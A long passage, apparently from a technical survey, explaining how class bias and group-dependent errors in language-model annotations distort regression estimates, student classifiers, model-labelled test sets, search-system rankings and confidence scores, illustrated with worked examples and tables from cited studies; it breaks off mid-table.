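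With three or more labels, a class bias can create a false difference between groups even when the model's error rates are the same in each. Suppose a model labels 40% of tweets that oppose a policy as neutral and makes no other mistakes, which is a milder form of the neutrality bias in Kotte's audit. In one party 60% of tweets oppose the policy, in another 20% do, and in both 20% are neutral. The model labels 44% of the first party's tweets as neutral and 28% of the second's, so the first party seems much more reluctant to take a side.

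For a regression, *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) gives the general result. If *Z* is 1 for one group and 0 for the other, then in a large sample:

estimated slope = true slope + Cov(Z, error) / Var(Z)

With two groups, the last term is the average error in one group minus the average error in the other. On the forum, the model overstates hate by 17.5 points for politics and by 8.5 points for sport, which creates the false gap of 9 points. If a model's errors are half a point too high for one group and half a point too low for the other, they can average zero overall, but the gap is still wrong by a full point. Checking only the total would therefore miss the problem, and in one of Kotte's tests the total looked perfect for Zephyr.

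Many features of a text could cause such differences, including party names and length. Human coders partly judge a political statement by the party it comes from, and *Bias in LLMs as Annotators* (2024) proposes that a model will do the same, because a party's name carries a lot of information about what usually follows it. Length could matter when long texts are labelled in pieces. Relins and Birks split logs of more than 400 words into segments, up to 14 for the longest. If a team counted a log as positive whenever any segment was, a 5% false alarm rate per segment would become 51% for a log with 14 segments, assuming independent errors. Any type of incident that produces long logs would then seem to involve vulnerable people more often.

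A trend compares one day with another. Dobi and colleagues report that changes in the mix of topics and in how the model interprets borderline cases often cause more day-to-day movement than sampling error does. The model's set-up can change its false alarm rate. On one policy, the rate for GPT-5.4 at a high reasoning setting was 2.7 points below that of a single human reviewer, and 2.3 points above it when the prompt contained the full policy document. The test set probably had more borderline items than an ordinary day's views, so the difference in production would be smaller. But for a violation that makes up 0.1% of views, even a 0.1-point difference would make the violation appear twice as common.

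Researchers need human labels from each group to detect differential error. Fang and colleagues advise those who plan to compare subgroups to stratify the reference sample by subgroup. To reliably distinguish a false alarm rate of 20% from one of 10%, a team would need about 200 harmless comments from each section.

### Interviews with refugees and their hosts

*Using Large Language Models for Qualitative Analysis can Introduce Serious Bias* (Ashwin, Chhabra and Rao, 2023) is an early warning about this bias. The study used 2,407 interviews from Cox's Bazar, Bangladesh, in which Rohingya refugees and local residents talked about their hopes for their eldest child. Trained sociologists had coded 789 of the interviews, and the researchers compared those codes with the ones produced by GPT-3.5 and two versions of Llama 2 on 19 categories, such as religious aspirations or a low budget for education.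 Each prompt contained a definition and four worked examples.

All three models assigned most of the codes too often. Most codes apply to few of the answers in an interview, so false alarms outnumber missed cases, as they do at Pinterest. The inflation was also uneven. The sociologists found secular aspirations about 1.2 times as often as religious ones, while GPT-3.5's ratio was about three to one. Someone relying on GPT-3.5 would have concluded that these parents' hopes were far more secular than religious.

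Ashwin and colleagues then tested whether the errors were related to traits of the people interviewed, including refugee status, sex, education and income, and found that they were for many of the codes. This test alone doesn't prove differential error. If 10% of posts in one forum and 20% in another are hateful, Annotator A overstates the first share by 17.5 points and the second by 15, so its errors are related to the forum even though its error rates are the same in both. The test would find such a relationship for any annotator that shrinks a real gap.

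The regressions are stronger evidence. In the sociologists' codes, refugees have low educational ambitions significantly more often than hosts. In GPT-3.5's codes, they have them less often, but the difference is not significant. Parents whose eldest child is a boy do not differ significantly from those whose eldest is a girl in the sociologists' codes, but in GPT-3.5's codes the parents of boys have low ambitions significantly more often. Shrinkage would reduce the difference between refugees and hosts, but it could not create the one between parents of boys and parents of girls.

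The models worked from machine translations of the Bengali interviews, which may have added errors. However, small classifiers trained on the sociologists' codes used the same interviews, and their errors were related to the interviewees' traits for only one of the 19 codes. The models are old, but Ashwin and colleagues reached the same conclusion in the 2025 journal version, which adds Llama 3 to its keywords.

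### The choice of model as a hidden variable

If different models have different error rates, replacing one with another can change a study's result. Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024) show this in *Large Language Models* with examples from finance and political economy, where changing the model or the wording of the prompt altered the size, sign and significance of the estimates. They argue that without a sample of human labels a researcher can't tell which estimate to believe.

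Yang and Wang (2026), in *Benchmark Illusion*, show why a model's accuracy isn't enough to tell whether its labels will distort a comparison. They simulated 10,000 patients, half of whom received a new antibiotic, and had three annotators judge from the medical notes whether each patient had had an adverse reaction. The drug's true effect was 1.0 on the log-odds scale, or reactions in about 50% of treated patients and 30% of the others.

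| Errors of the simulated annotator | Accuracy | Estimated effect (truth: 1.0) |
|---|---|---|
| Flips 15% of all labels at random | 85.0% | 0.62 |
| Misses 25% of reactions in treated patients, 1% in others | 93.6% | 0.37 |
| Misses 3% of reactions in treated patients, 30% in others | 93.8% | 1.43 |

The least accurate annotator comes closest to the truth on the low side, and its error is the usual shrinkage caused by equal error rates. The two accurate annotators have nearly the same accuracy, but one makes the drug look much safer than it is and the other makes it look more dangerous. Yang and Wang correctly explain that the estimate is unbiased only if the errors average zero in every group. They then paraphrase this condition as equal error rates for patients with and without a reaction and for both treatments. Equal error rates are not enough, because the annotator that flips labels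 at random has them and still gives 0.62.

They also re-analysed two published studies with eight open models each. The first was a trial of a reading programme with 5,494 pupils in 30 American schools, in which human graders had scored the children's essays. The programme raised the graders' scores for social studies essays by 0.44. It raised every model's scores too, but by less, between 0.19 and 0.35.

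Random noise in the scores could explain some of that shrinkage, but probably not all of it. If noise were the only problem, the model that agreed best with the graders should have come closest to 0.44. GPT-oss-120B had the highest correlation with the graders' scores, 0.73, but gave a modest effect, while Gemma 3 27B had a correlation of 0.65 and gave the largest effect. So the models probably also scored the two groups' essays somewhat differently.

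The second study covered economic news on Russia's largest state television network. In the original analysis, which used labels from crowd workers, the reports linked Russian officials to good news more often than to bad news, by about 24 percentage points. With labels from two of the eight models, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen2.5 72B, the result reversed, and officials appeared mostly in connection with bad news. Labels from GPT-oss-120B supported the original finding but differed from Gemma's on half of the news items.

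Different error rates for good and bad news would produce this reversal, but the reversal doesn't show that the two models are wrong. Whether a report attributes a bad harvest to an official is often a matter of interpretation, and the crowd workers' labels are open to dispute too. Still, a researcher who had used only one model would have reported whichever finding that model produced, with no sign of a problem.

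### Wrong conclusions across 2,361 hypotheses

Baumann and colleagues designed their experiments, introduced in an earlier section, to measure how common such failures are. They ran 18 models from the Llama 3, Qwen, Gemma 3 and GPT-4o families on 37 labelling tasks from 21 datasets, with five to seven prompts per task, and collected 13 million labels. They then formulated 2,361 hypotheses. Each concerns whether a label is more common in one of two groups of texts within a task, split by a fact such as the author's sex or whether the text contains a certain word.

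For every hypothesis, Baumann and colleagues ran one regression with the human labels and one with each set of model labels, about 1.4 million regressions in total, and compared the conclusions. They counted a false effect when a difference was significant with the model labels but not with the human labels, a missed effect when it was significant only with the human labels, and a reversed effect when it was significant with both but in opposite directions. The overall error rate is half the sum of the three rates, which gives equal weight to hypotheses with and without an effect.

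| Labels from | Invented | Missed | Reversed | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.3% | 31.7% | 4.3% | 31.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 25.7% | 32.4% | 5.0% | 31.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.3% | 37.0% | 6.9% | 36.6% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 25.8% | 59.1% | 15.7% | 50.3% |
| Random guessing | 8.0% | 93.0% | 4.3% | 52.6% |

Labels from the strongest models led to a wrong conclusion for about 31% of hypotheses, and labels from the smallest for about half. Missed effects outnumbered invented ones for every model, as expected if shrinkage is the most common problem. Even when a model's labels showed the right effect, its size was usually wrong. Only 2.7% of GPT-4o's correct findings were within 10% of the effect size in the human labels.

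Random labels, whose errors are unrelated to the groups being compared, lead to far fewer false effects than model labels do. That alone doesn't show that the models' errors differ between groups, because an effect counts as false whenever the human labels give a p-value above 0.05, even 0.06. A good annotator's labels will often give a similar p-value, which may fall just below 0.05, but random labels won't. Close to the threshold, the models' labels produced a false effect in up to 70% of cases. A fairer test compares a model's labels with correct labels to which random errors have been added until their F1 score matches the model's. For several models and tasks, the model's labels still led to more wrong conclusions, so its errors were worse than random ones.

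The study measures all labelling error together, without separating class bias from random mistakes or errors tied to a group. Its results also don't transfer directly to current practice. The newest models in it date from 2025, and stronger models label better, so the rates are probably lower today. On the other hand, Baumann and colleagues removed texts on which the human annotators disagreed, and models are most likely to mislabel those texts.

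A high F1 score offered limited protection against wrong conclusions. On one task, a set-up with a weighted F1 of 0.93 still got half the hypotheses wrong. Baumann and colleagues could explain only 15% of the variation in the risk of such errors. Of that 15%, the F1 score accounted for about 8% and the wording of the prompt for less than 1%, so researchers have little basis for judging whether a particular result is safe. Because of this difficulty, Baumann and colleagues compared 21 remedies, most of which use human labels.

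The same experiments show how easily someone could exploit these errors. For 94.4% of the hypotheses without an effect, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant one, and for 68.3% of those with an effect, at least one reversed it. Even with only the seven best models, a false effect was possible in 69.7% of cases. A researcher who tries several prompts and keeps the one with the clearest result can produce a false or reversed effect unintentionally, and a reader who sees only the final prompt cannot tell.

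## How class bias enters the classifiers and test sets built from the labels

Labelling each text with a large model costs money, so a team with millions of texts often pays for a few thousand labels and trains a student classifier on them. The student is usually a small model such as RoBERTa, which has about 130 million parameters and can label new texts quickly and cheaply. But the student also learns the large model's errors and repeats them on texts that the large model never labelled.

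### What a student learns from biased labels

Training adjusts a classifier until its predicted probabilities match the labels as closely as possible. If a language model supplied the labels, the classifier learns to predict that model's answers, whether or not they are correct.

Let *h* be the probability that a comment with a given wording is hateful. It can lie between 0 and 1, because the same words can be an attack in one thread and a joke among friends in another. Assume that the annotator's errors depend only on the true class, so that it misses every hateful comment with the same probability and wrongly flags every harmless one with the same probability. The student then sees the label "hateful" with probability

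sensitivity × *h* + false alarm rate × (1 − *h*)

For Annotator A this is 0.95*h* + 0.20(1 − *h*), or 0.20 + 0.75*h*. A student that picks the more likely label flags a comment when this value exceeds 0.5, which happens when *h* is above 0.4. A student trained on correct labels would flag a comment only when *h* is above 0.5.

| Labels from | Probability that the student sees "hateful" | Student flags a comment when |
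|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 + 0.75*h* | *h* > 0.40 |
| B | 0.02 + 0.38*h* | never |
| C | 0.10 + 0.80*h* | *h* > 0.50 |
| Guesser | 0.02 + 0.80*h* | *h* > 0.60 |

With Annotator B, the probability never exceeds 0.40, even for a comment that is certainly hateful. Annotator B identifies 40% of the hateful comments, but the classifier trained on its labels identifies none.

Whether the count is correct doesn't show whether the labels are safe to train on. The guesser's count is exactly right, but its student is too strict. Annotator C's student has exactly the right cut-off even though C's count is far too high. With miss rate *m* and false alarm rate *f*, the student's cut-off is (0.5 − *f*) / (1 − *m* − *f*), which equals 0.5 whenever the two error rates are the same.

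With another 100,000 labels from A, the student would estimate 0.20 + 0.75*h* more precisely, but its estimate would not get closer to *h*.

By the same algebra, a student can be more accurate than its labeller. Suppose every comment on the forum is either clearly hateful or clearly harmless. A wrongly flags a fifth of the harmless ones at random, so four out of five similar harmless comments still have the right label. The student therefore calls all of them harmless, and labels that are 81.5% accurate would produce a perfect student. The student's scores also rise in a straight line with *h*, so they rank the comments correctly. Even B's student would work if the team lowered its cut-off from 0.5 to 0.21 (0.02 + 0.38 × 0.5), but the team would need human labels to measure B's error rates and work out that number.

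### Errors that depend on the text

*Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (2025), a paper on finding wrong labels in training data, distinguishes errors that depend only on the true class from errors that also depend on the features of the text. It treats the second kind as the general case, and the mistakes described in earlier sections, such as flagging insults to politicians, are of this kind. *Where LLM Annotators Fail* (2026) reports errors like these in data arranged as a network of linked items, where a language model's error rate varied between clusters of similar items and the true class alone did not explain the variation.

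Systematic labelling errors don't average out in training. Suppose a fifth of the harmless comments insult a public figure, and a labeller flags 60% of those as hateful and 5% of the other harmless comments. Its false alarm rate is 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 5% = 16%. A student classifier trained on these labels learns the most common label for each kind of comment, so it flags all of the insults and none of the other harmless comments, and its false alarm rate is 20%. If the labeller had flagged only 40% of the insults, its own rate would have been 12% and the student's would have been zero. The student is therefore more accurate than the labeller on some kinds of text and less accurate on others.

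In chess, a program can measure label errors directly by checking claims about a game against its moves. In *CHSM8* (2026), the open model Gemma 4 31B wrote labels describing chess games, and 3.02 million sets of them were used to train a much smaller student model. The facts of the game contradicted 4.7% of Gemma's labels and 4.5% of the student's. If Gemma's mistakes had been random, the student should have lost most of them after training on three million examples. The student also matched Gemma's labels slightly better than a second run of Gemma did, because the student always gives the most likely claim, without sampling noise.

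### Small students and small labellers

The most detailed experiment on ordinary text classification is in *Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk* (Lu and Smith, 2025). Lu and Smith trained RoBERTa on human labels and on labels from the 3- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, an open model from Alibaba. The Qwen models received three worked examples per prompt and could only output a permitted label. Lu and Smith used at most 5,000 training texts per dataset, trained each classifier five times, and tested every classifier against the original human labels. The table gives the average macro-F1.

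| Dataset | Human labels | Qwen2.5 3B labels | Qwen2.5 7B labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, positive or negative | 93.8 | 93.3 | 92.9 |
| Product listings, four categories | 96.2 | 66.6 | 92.9 |
| Manifesto sentences about past, present or future | 79.4 | 41.9 | 60.6 |
| Tweets with hate speech, offensive language or neither | 75.2 | 65.2 | 56.5 |

The source of the labels hardly mattered on film reviews, which are an easy and balanced task. On the tweets, most of which are offensive without being hate speech, accuracy fell by 7 points with the 7B labels (91.1% to 83.9%) and macro-F1 fell by 19. The larger drop in macro-F1 suggests that performance fell most on the rare classes. Lu and Smith read the errors and found that the labeller and its student both did consistently worse on minority classes, as expected from the derivation for Annotator B. They don't publish error rates by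 class, so the direction of the errors is uncertain. The larger labeller also produced a worse student than the smaller one on the tweets.

The students were also unstable across training runs. On the manifesto sentences, 82% of the test texts received the same label in all five runs with human labels, compared with 50% with the 3B labels and 30% with the 7B labels. The students may be unstable because biased labels compress their scores into a narrow range. B's student gives scores between 0.02 and 0.40, so a slightly different training run can move an obviously hateful comment that scores 0.40 above the classification threshold.

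Lu and Smith also found that students trained on model labels stop improving earlier as the training set grows. They explain this by splitting a student's expected error into two parts:

expected error ≈ distance from the truth to the labeller + distance from the labeller to the student

More labels shrink only the second distance. This argument is sound for probabilities, but it doesn't always carry over to the final labels. Annotator C's label probabilities are far from the truth, yet its student still picks the right label every time. Whether a plateau in the probabilities harms the classifier depends on where the errors fall.

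They then tried two repairs on the 7B labels. Entropy filtering ranks the texts by how evenly the labeller spreads its probability over the classes, then replaces up to 5% or 25% of the labels with human ones, starting with the least certain. The consistency ensemble prompts the labeller several times with different worked examples and uses a human label wherever the answer changes.

| Dataset | 7B labels | With entropy filtering | With consistency ensemble | Human labels |
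|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product listings | 92.9 | 91.9 | 95.2 | 96.2 |
| Manifesto sentences | 60.6 | 62.5 | 78.0 | 79.4 |
| Tweets | 56.5 | 61.4 | 74.1 | 75.2 |

Lu and Smith write that the repairs recover 60% to 75% of the lost performance, but by their own figures, entropy filtering recovers only about 10% and 26% of the gap in macro-F1 on the two hard datasets, while the ensemble recovers more than 90%. Filtering also lowered accuracy on the tweets from 83.9% to 81.6%, and the share of tweets with the same label in every run fell from 77% to 56%. Filtering can only replace errors that the labeller was unsure about. Both methods require human labels, but Lu and Smith don't report how many labels the ensemble replaced, so part of its success may come from using more human labels.

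### Larger labellers

The 3B and 7B versions of Qwen2.5 were small even when they came out in 2024. *Error-Type-Aware Loss Reweighting for Robust Named Entity Recognition with Noisy LLM Labels* (Merdjanovska, Golde and Akbik, 2026) used two much larger models, gpt-oss-120b and the 235-billion-parameter version of Qwen3. The task was to find names in a text and classify each one by type, such as person, place or disease. The table gives F1 scores on human-labelled test texts.

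| Dataset | Student of human labels | Language model itself | Student of the language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| OntoNotes | 82.0 | 66.2 | 65.5 |
| NoiseBench | 94.8 | 83.5 | 84.4 |
| BC5CDR | 85.4 | 74.2 | 71.2 |
| Wikigold | 79.7 | 73.4 | 70.3 |

The students scored within about three points of their labeller, and 9 to 17 points below students trained on human labels. Few of the labelling errors seem to have averaged out in training, which suggests that they depended on the wording of the texts.

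Labelling names in text is a very unbalanced classification task, because most words aren't part of any name. The direction of the errors depended on the dataset and the prompt. On BC5CDR, a set of biomedical abstracts, between 49% and 63% of the labelling errors were missed names. On Wikigold, 64% of gpt-oss's errors were false alarms with one prompt, while another prompt produced a fairly even mixture of false alarms and missed names.

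Merdjanovska and colleagues propose a repair that needs no human labels. During training, the method drops a word from the calculation when the student disagrees with the word's label and isn't confident in its own answer. It can do this for one kind of suspected error at a time, and the best version was usually the one that targeted the most common error. Ignoring suspected missed names worked best on BC5CDR, while ignoring suspected false alarms raised the student's F1 from 60.2 to 64.8 on the Wikigold labels that had too many false alarms. Most gains were smaller, averaging 0.8 to 2.0 points per dataset. A team would also need to know which kind of error its labeller tends to make to choose the right version, because applying the method to all suspected errors at once often made the student worse.

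Classifiers trained on a language model's labels sometimes match or beat those trained on human labels. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, the study of TikTok comments about immigration, trained four small models on 3,800 labels from people or from a language model. The models trained on GPT labels matched or slightly beat those trained on human labels, and the models trained on Qwen labels did slightly worse. The researchers then used the language models to label 24,774 comments, which cost a tenth as much as the 3,800 human labels. Trained on the larger set of GPT labels, three of the four small models beat their human-label versions by 0.024 to 0.045 in macro-F1. On those three, the F1 score for the rarer, hostile class was 0.638 to 0.656, against 0.573 to 0.599 with human labels.

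Annotator A flagged too many comments about border control, and this bias towards the rare class may even have helped its student. When a classifier's probabilities are accurate, the cut-off that gives the highest F1 is half of that highest F1, so with F1 scores around 0.6 the best cut-off is near 0.3. A student trained on correct labels uses 0.5 by default and flags too few comments. Annotator A's bias would lower its student's cut-off to 0.4, closer to the best value. If that is part of the explanation, the team could have got the same gain from human labels by lowering the cut-off.

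### A student of biased news labels

Horych, Mandl and colleagues (2024), in *The Promises and Pitfalls of LLM Annotations in Dataset Labeling*, obtained similarly mixed results on detecting news sentences that are biased in their choice of words. Three open models (Zephyr 7B, OpenChat 3.5 and Llama 2 13B) labelled 64,712 sentences by majority vote. Each prompt included up to eight similar sentences that experts had labelled, with explanations written by GPT-4. The researchers then dropped sentences until half of those from each part of the political spectrum were labelled biased, leaving 48,330. They trained RoBERTa on about 34,000 of these and compared it with a copy trained on about 3,000 expert labels.

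The scores below are Matthews correlation coefficients, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. The expert labels came from the BABE collection, and BASIL is a separate collection that neither student was trained on.

| Labeller or classifier | BABE score | BABE precision / recall | BASIL score | BASIL precision / recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single language model | 0.614 | 0.83 / 0.83 | – | – |
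| Majority vote of three | 0.639 | 0.85 / 0.82 | – | – |
| Student of the vote, 34,000 labels | 0.662 | 0.88 / 0.81 | 0.205 | 0.17 / 0.50 |
| Student of the vote, 3,000 labels | 0.638 | 0.83 / 0.86 | 0.201 | 0.14 / 0.70 |
| Student of experts, 3,000 labels | 0.678 | 0.92 / 0.77 | 0.174 | 0.17 / 0.38 |

The student classifier outperformed all three of its labellers and their majority vote, which the derivation allows when some of the errors are random. On BABE, the experts' own dataset, it scored close to the classifier trained on the experts' labels. On BASIL it scored higher, and Horych and colleagues found the difference statistically significant. When trained on 3,000 labels, it scored lower than the expert-trained classifier on BABE, so much of its performance came from the number of labels.

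The classifier trained on the language models' labels leaned further towards "biased" than the one trained on the experts' labels. Going by the ratio of recall to precision, it labelled about 2.9 times as many BASIL sentences biased as the human annotators did. The ratio was 2.3 for the classifier trained on the experts' labels and about five for a smaller one trained on the language models' labels. The labellers may not be the only cause. Earlier work that Horych and colleagues cite put the share of biased sentences in news articles at about 10%, and a classifier trained on a half-and-half mixture will label far too many sentences biased. The first two classifiers also often mistook bias in the choice of information, which BASIL labels separately, for loaded wording.

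Horych and colleagues also tested the classifiers on edited sentences. When they inserted loaded words such as "shockingly" into neutral sentences, the classifier trained on language-model labels changed its label to "biased" in 66% of cases, compared with 41% for the one trained on expert labels. But when they swapped one minority group for another, which should not affect the label, the classifier trained on language-model labels kept its label in 85% of cases, compared with 90% for the other. It also kept its label slightly less often when they swapped places and names. Each classifier was trained only once, so the small differences could be due to chance.

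A team that has some human labels can also combine them with a language model's labels. In *LLM-Guided Co-Training for Text Classification*, Rahman and Caragea (2025) first trained two small classifiers on separate halves of a small human-labelled set. They then weighted the language model's label for each text by how strongly and how steadily each classifier agreed with it. In further training, each classifier used the weights produced by the other, to keep the two from simply reinforcing each other's mistakes. A final round of training used the human labels again. The finished pair beat the language models, which were small open ones with at most 14 billion parameters, on four of five datasets.

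### Dialect and hate speech

Group bias can also pass from the labels to a classifier trained on them. In *Large Language Model Annotation Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Okpala and Cheng (2025) had models including GPT-4 and Llama 3 label seven hate-speech datasets, then trained classifiers on the labels for each dataset. The classifiers assigned tweets in African-American English to categories such as hateful, offensive or abusive more often than tweets in Standard American English, and had a higher false alarm rate on the African-American English tweets.

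This can happen even if the student isn't told the dialect, because it can detect the dialect from the words. Suppose a labeller finds 95% of hateful comments in each of two dialects, but wrongly flags 30% of the harmless comments in the first and 15% in the second. The formula for the student's cut-off gives 0.31 for the first dialect and 0.44 for the second. The student would label plainly harmless comments as harmless in both dialects, but it would treat the same ambiguous remark as hateful in the first and harmless in the second.

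Human labels have the same problem. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (2019) trained classifiers on five human-labelled datasets, and in almost every case they put tweets associated with Black users in the abusive categories more often. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019) found that models trained on widely used datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African-American English offensive. Without comparing against a classifier trained on human labels for the same texts, it is hard to tell whether a language model has made this bias worse or only reproduced it.

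People and language models respond differently to one remedy, which is telling them a tweet's dialect. In the 2019 study, human annotators who were told that a tweet was in African-American English were significantly less likely to label it offensive. When Okpala and Cheng added the dialect to the models' prompts, the models put a larger share of African-American English tweets in the abusive categories.

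Newer labellers still show the preference. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) compared 19 models' ratings of texts in the two dialects. Eighteen rated the African-American English texts more toxic, and all 19 rated them less professional in tone and their writers less educated. The average gap was much smaller for toxicity (0.091) than for professional tone (0.774). The study did not train classifiers on these ratings, so the size of the effect on a classifier trained on a 2026 model's labels remains unknown.

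### Test sets that a model has labelled

Researchers can find these problems only by testing the student against labels from another source. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) describes a small classifier for unsafe text, trained on labels from Meta's safety model Llama Guard 3 8B. The developers chose Llama Guard because it scored best on a human-checked benchmark, though its macro-F1 was only 0.517. They did not use it to label the test set, because the test would then have measured how well the classifier agreed with Llama Guard.

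Such a benchmark can be misleading. In the forum example, suppose the team scores three classifiers on a test set labelled by Annotator B.

| Classifier | Accuracy against the truth | Accuracy against B's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 100% | 92.2% |
| Never flags anything | 90% | 94.2% |
| Copies B's errors exactly | 92.2% | 100% |

Measured against B's labels, a perfect classifier has lower accuracy than either a copy of B or a classifier that never flags anything. The student trained on B's labels never flags anything, so a team that also tested on those labels would see 94.2% accuracy from a model that can't find a single hateful comment. The F1 score for the hateful class would reveal this failure, because the student scores 0, but the perfect classifier would still score only 0.51 and the copy of B would score 1.

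### Inflated relevance labels

Search research depends heavily on test collections, which are test sets made up of queries, documents, and labels for how relevant a document is to a query, often on a scale from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (perfectly relevant). The best known come from TREC, a series of evaluations run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose trained assessors read and label the documents. Developers run competing search systems on the same queries and compare how many relevant documents each system puts near the top of its results.

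In *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant*, Alaofi, Scholer and colleagues (2024) had nine language models label 4,222 query-passage pairs from the TREC collections of 2021 and 2022. NIST assessors had judged 33% of the passages relevant (grade 2 or 3). The error rates below are calculated from the precision and the share of pairs labelled relevant that the paper reports for its simplest prompt.

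| Model | Share labelled relevant (people: 33%) | Sensitivity | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32% | 67% | 15% |
| GPT-4 | 53% | 90% | 35% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 61% | 90% | 46% |
| Llama 3 70B | 63% | 93% | 48% |
| Command-R+ | 84% | 99% | 77% |

Four of the five models lean strongly towards "relevant". GPT-4o leans slightly the other way, but its misses and false alarms nearly cancel, so its share of "relevant" labels is almost exactly right. When the prompt asked for a rationale first, GPT-4's share fell to 31%, so the lean depends on the prompt. Several of these models agreed with the NIST assessors about as well as human assessors agreed with each other in earlier studies, and that agreement hid the one-sided errors.

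Many of the passages wrongly labelled relevant contained the words of the query. To test whether those words caused the errors, Alaofi and colleagues generated passages of 100 random words and inserted the query at a random point. With the simplest prompt, GPT-4 rated about 26% of these passages perfectly relevant. GPT-4o made this error much less often. Most models made more errors when the researchers inserted the query into a real but irrelevant passage.

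Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, tested four small open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on TREC data from 2019 and 2020. On the four-point scale, the models gave between 45% and 67% of passages a higher grade than the human assessors did, and between 5% and 12% a lower one. With only two labels, they overrated 19% to 45% and underrated 2% to 11%. These are shares of all passages, so some of the imbalance may exist only because irrelevant passages are more common, as with Annotator C, but in most cases it is too large for that to explain all of it. The models typically erred by grading an irrelevant passage as marginally or moderately relevant, and they rarely gave one the top grade.

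Yu and colleagues also added single sentences to irrelevant passages. One sentence answered the query "do goldfish grow" without using its words, by stating that "these orange cyprinids" get bigger throughout their lives. Most models graded such passages 1 or 2, and rarely 3. Some models also gave higher grades when the added sentence mentioned "goldfish" and "grow" only as an example of word grouping. Adding the query itself led Gemma 3 4B to rate most of the irrelevant passages perfectly relevant, while Mistral 7B and Qwen3 8B were relatively robust. All four models gave passages lower grades when they were shortened without changing their meaning.

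### Why the ranking of search systems often survives

Inflated labels give every search system too high a score, but developers mostly want to know which system is better, and the evidence on that question is more favourable. *Jev-as-a-Judge for Brazilian Portuguese Information Retrieval* (Fernandes and Pereira, 2026) tested Jev, a model that TypeSafe AI released in September 2026 to make structured decisions instead of writing text. On NormasTCU, a collection of Brazilian regulations labelled by experts, Jev's label matched the experts' for only 55% of 812 pairs. Jev gave a higher grade to 45% of the documents that the experts had judged irrelevant.

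Fernandes and Pereira then ranked 15 search systems, once with the experts' labels and once with Jev's. They compared the rankings with Kendall's tau, which is the share of system pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. On nDCG@10, a measure that is higher when a system places high-graded documents near the top of its first ten results, tau was 0.92, so only about four of the 105 pairs changed order. On a second collection, of legislative proposals, tau was 0.93 for 16 systems. Jev's errors there were mostly in the opposite direction, and it gave a lower grade than the expert to 41% of the documents the expert had judged fully relevant. Rankings from two different human assessors typically correlate at a little over 0.9, so Fernandes and Pereira treat the two sets of labels as equivalent for ranking systems.

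Labels that give nearly half the documents a wrong grade can still rank systems almost correctly, for the same reason that Annotator A can compare two forums. Suppose that, on average over many queries, 60% of one system's top ten results are truly relevant and 50% of another's. With GPT-4's error rates from the table, the first system would score 0.35 + 0.55 × 0.6 = 68% and the second 62.5%. Both scores are too high, and the gap has shrunk from 10 points to 5.5, but the better system is still ahead. Averaging over many queries also removes much of the random error. Fernandes and Pereira cite a large earlier study in which rankings agreed less for single topics than for the overall averages.

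The ranking of search systems can be wrong when the labeller's errors favour one system. This is differential error, with search systems in place of forums. Suppose 50% of the passages returned by a keyword-matching system are relevant, against 55% for a meaning-matching system. The labeller finds 90% of the relevant passages from both. It also wrongly accepts half of the keyword system's irrelevant passages, because they contain the query words, but only a quarter of the other system's. The labeller therefore marks 70% of the keyword system's passages as relevant and about 61% of the other's, which reverses the ranking.

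| System | Truly relevant | Labelled relevant |
|---|---|---|
| Matches keywords | 50% | 0.90 × 50% + 0.50 × 50% = 70% |
| Matches meaning | 55% | 0.90 × 55% + 0.25 × 45% = 61% |

The worse system now leads by nine points. Whether this happens in practice depends on which systems are compared. The 15 systems in the NormasTCU test included both keyword and meaning-based search, and their ranking stayed much the same, which is reassuring about that labeller on long legal texts.

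Kendall's tau can also be high when the best systems are ranked wrongly, because it counts every pair of systems equally, including pairs in which one is far better than the other. Developers usually care about the few best. When Fernandes and Pereira ranked the systems by the position of the first relevant document instead, tau was still 0.90 and 0.92, but some of the top systems changed places. They also report that earlier studies on Brazilian collections found similar rankings for graded measures such as nDCG, but not for the share of relevant documents in the first ten results.

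A harder case arises when a search system uses a language model to order its results and the same model or a similar one supplies the test labels. Yu and colleagues warn that a preference the models share can then be mistaken for an improvement. In Fernandes and Pereira's second experiment, using Jev to reorder the results of a keyword search raised nDCG@10 from 0.333 to 0.633 on Quati, a collection of short web passages whose reference labels came from language models. On NormasTCU, a collection of long regulations labelled by human experts, it rose from 0.356 to 0.403. Some of the larger gain could come from agreement between models about what looks relevant. But short passages may also be easier than long regulations, and the two experiments used different prompts and numbers of candidates. Only human labels for Quati could separate these explanations.

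## What confidence scores show when one class is wrong

Biased labels do less harm if a team knows which ones to doubt. Reading all 10,000 forum comments would defeat the purpose of using a model, so the team needs a way to find the labels most likely to be wrong. The obvious candidate is a confidence score, a number that comes with each label and should equal the probability that the label is right.

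### Three kinds of score

Token-probability confidence is the probability of the chosen label divided by the total probability of all the permitted labels, such as the 0.60 for "hateful" calculated earlier. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) found in *Know When You're Wrong* that this division made the score better at separating right answers from wrong ones for all the models and tasks they tried.

Verbalised confidence is a score that the model writes in its answer. The prompt asks for a label and a percentage, and the model responds with something like "hateful, 85%".

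The third kind measures agreement between repeated answers. The team sends the same prompt several times at a temperature above zero and uses the share of answers with the most common label as the score. With four runs and two labels, this score can only be 50%, 75% or 100%.

*Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé, 2026) compared the three on four datasets covering sentiment, question topics and the match between products and searches. The table gives averages for Qwen3-32B. The AUC is the share of pairs, each with one right and one wrong label, in which the right label has the higher confidence. To calculate the calibration error, the researcher sorts the labels into bands by confidence, then averages the gaps between each band's average confidence and its share of correct labels, weighting each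 gap by the size of the band.

| Score | AUC | Calibration error | Cost (label alone = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
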